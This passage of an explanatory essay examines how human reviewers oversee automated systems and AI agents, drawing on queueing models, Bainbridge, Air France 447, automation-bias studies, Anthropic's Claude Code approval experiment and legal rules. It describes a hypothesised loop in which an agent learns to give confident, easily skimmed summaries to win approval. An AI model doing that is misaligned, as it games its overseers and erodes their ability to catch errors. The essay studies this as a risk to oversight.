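Hiring enough people for an average day doesn't solve the problem either, because *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* points out that balancing work over a month is different from balancing it daily. Cases also bunch together within a day. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, where cases arrive at random and take varying times, the average wait is

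u/(1 − u) × the average review time,

where u is the share of the day that the reviewer is busy. With four-minute reviews, the wait is 16 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 76 minutes at 95%. A wait of 76 minutes from 02:40 would have left the night manager four minutes to decide about the valve.

The threshold should therefore change with the length of the queue, as Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* In their model, the system defers a case when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes. Suppose each waiting case costs the company 50p every four minutes. A reading that joins nine others at the end of the day adds £5 in waiting costs, including the time its own review takes. The threshold for that reading is 3% + (£2 + £5)/£100 = 10%. With the same queue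 earlier in the day, the threshold would be higher, because later arrivals would have to wait too.

Raising the threshold makes the software's errors harder to detect, because the company finds out whether the software was right only on the cases that someone reviews. If a few lucky results make the software look reliable at a given confidence level, the company may stop reviewing cases at that level and never discover its mistake. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose guards against this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until enough reviews come back.

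Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, which becomes less realistic as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases instead of the typical 50. The paper's method counts the cases each person has handled and sends fewer as the person tires. It beat methods that treat people as equally accurate all day, but the researchers simulated the tiredness with curves based on psychological studies. In one curve, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, and later falls towards 70%. A company would have to measure whether its own reviewers follow a similar pattern.

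### Why the remaining cases are harder

These calculations also assume that reviewers are equally good at every case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial plants, explains why that is unlikely. She observed that designers automate the easy work and leave operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs that the designers cannot think how to automate.

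The operator also loses practice. Someone who used to handle 2,000 alarms a year may now see 100, all of them unusual. Bainbridge reports that experienced operators could move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while beginners overshot in both directions. She argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may become a beginner again. If the readings swing after such a person takes over, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged a control. Early automated plants could rely on staff who had run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience.

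The person may also receive the case without its history. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A short written account of what is known and what nobody has checked, like the operator's message at 02:40, can partly make up for the lost preparation.

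Asking the operator to watch the machine continuously doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, the company's software might respond to a leaking main by pumping harder, so pressure looks normal until the pumps reach their limit.

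Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is a short argument that draws on studies of factories and aircraft. It applies most when a person has to act quickly, since she accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. A reviewer who can spend an afternoon on an odd meter reading is in a much better position than an operator who has ten minutes to close a valve.

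### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot at very short notice in June 2009. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors as it crossed the Atlantic at night. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

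All the speed readings were valid again after about a minute, and the crew could have kept the plane safe by holding its angle and engine power roughly steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the plane was already falling, and had to work out what had happened from confusing displays. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

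The BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The BEA recommended regular training in manual flying and in recovering from a stall.

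One accident can't show how often handovers fail, and other crews who lost their speed readings in the same way kept control. But flight 447 shows that a case can be hard for the person who receives it even when the right response is simple.

### Bias, lost skill and habitual approval

People can follow a machine's wrong suggestion even when there is no emergency, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was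 wrong.

There is also some evidence that people lose skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so a drop of this size is worrying. However, the study did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without the software, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find.

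*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers who reviewed AI agents' proposed changes to public software projects, and analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first of ten stages of experience to 0.79 in the last. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not simply become more generous.

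Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers didn't measure code quality over time. The typical proposal was no smaller later in the study, but the work could have become easier in other ways. The change in reviewers' behaviour therefore doesn't show that they let more errors through.

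Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured missed errors. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which software checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands.

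The published totals also show how people did on the commands that the software missed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The dangerous commands that auto mode missed were therefore also harder for people to spot. If testers had reviewed the commands that auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

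Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands auto mode blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, though the experiment gives little reason to expect that a quick yes-or-no prompt is enough for that review.

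The kind of question may be part of the problem. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. People can often tell whether a plan is what they want. By contrast, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a setup program, which looks routine but gives permission for whatever code the program contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide. (Some reports involved both.)

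### Can better design keep reviewers alert?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make supervision worse because developers design them around the agent's work instead of the person's attention. Users have to pursue their own goal while checking plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. They begin to approve requests without much thought, and they become less able to judge the task as they do less of it themselves.

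Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers may approve anything that sounds confident. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of the agent, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not measure it in a deployed agent.

Their remedies fall into six groups.

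| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent presents a finished piece of work for review instead of asking about every step |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
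| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving the work |

Planted errors can provide direct evidence that a reviewer has stopped looking, but Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. The company could reduce this distrust by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and identifying each test afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff.

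The remedies also take up reviewers' time. Suppose each of the company's two reviewers spends an hour a day on breaks and practice. They would handle 30 fewer readings, and if all 30 came from the 15% group, the extra errors would cost £360. The company would recover that money if the breaks and practice kept the reviewers' error rate on the other 210 readings about 1.7 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. That seems achievable if reviewers' skills really decline, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test their remedies as a package, so the company would have to do so itself.

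Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people have to authorise an agent's actions as it works, whereas a search engine returns pages for them to judge. They partly agree with a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no screen design can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise.

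Anthropic's study of how people use Claude Code gives some evidence that people adapt. Experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each action, but they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

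The increase is hard to interpret. A new user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. The figures show that people who stop approving each step can still supervise the agent, but not whether their interruptions came in time or caught the serious mistakes.

### Meta's human callers

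Some cases that an AI system can't handle are easy for a person. In September 2026, Meta tested human callers for Muse, an AI agent that can phone businesses for its users. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, one employee said his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. For half of its employees, Meta let Muse pass calls to human contractors unless the employee opted out. A Meta vice-president wrote that in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%.

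She described the AI's rate only as "lower", so the size of the improvement is unknown. How Meta chose which calls to hand over is also unclear. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, describes them as calls that Muse could not complete, while Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that it isn't clear when a person takes over. If the contractors also made calls that Muse could have handled, their success rate would be a poor measure of how well people handle the calls it can't. But when a call fails only because the business refuses to talk to a machine, it makes sense that a person would succeed.

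The test failed on privacy. According to an employee's post that Koebler quotes, one tester shared information assuming that only an AI would see it, and learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta told staff that the contractors were trained to keep data safe, and an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another employee reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have made proper disclosures first, and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that employees had responded overwhelmingly positively, and that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

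Other companies have relied on people in the same way. Shivam recalls that Google told the New York Times in 2019 that a person started about a quarter of the calls made by Duplex, its phone-booking system, and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed human help. By these figures, people took part in about 36% of all calls.

As Bainbridge points out, a person who takes over needs to know what has already happened. In Meta's case, this also raises a privacy problem, because the more of the conversation the person sees, the more they learn about the user's private life. Someone who takes over a call about a disputed medical bill needs to know much more than a contractor who books a haircut, who needs only a name and a time. The user should therefore be able to decide whether to allow the handover before it happens.

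### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It would apply if a water company in the EU used software alone to decide which customers to cut off, but not if the software only decided when to run the pumps. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

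A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Under guidelines from EU data protection authorities, this doesn't count as human involvement unless the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The court considered how much the score determines the lender's decision, but neither the guidelines nor the judgment sets a test of how well reviewers catch errors.

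The EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in water supply. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems clear enough for users to interpret their output, with instructions that describe their accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

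These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

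Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to requiring that a reviewer can change the outcome, because the system must have a working override. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment could also refuse, and 86% of them approved the dangerous command. The Act sets neither a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch nor a limit on how many cases one person may handle.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, grades decisions by how much they affect people and the environment and how easily those effects can be reversed.

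| Level | Impact | Can the effects be reversed? | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Yes, and they are brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Probably, and they are short-term | The system |
| III | High | With difficulty, and they are ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | No, and they are permanent | A person |

This grading matches the earlier reasons for automating a minor, reversible precaution but not an irreversible step. It also leaves reviewers free for the decisions that matter most. The Directive requires departments to train staff and monitor the system's results, but it has no test that would reveal whether an official who makes the final decision at level IV copies the system's recommendation every time.

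Counting how often reviewers overrule the software isn't enough either. A reviewer who overrules 3% of its answers may have good software or may have stopped checking, and one who overrules 20% may be doing so at random, as most of the bail judges seemed to. The company could test its reviewers on 100 old meter readings that turned out to be leaks, labelling a random half "leak" and the other half "no leak". Reviewers who find 90% of the leaks labelled "leak" and 85% of those labelled "no leak" are judging the readings for themselves, while reviewers who find 90% and 15% are mostly copying the label.
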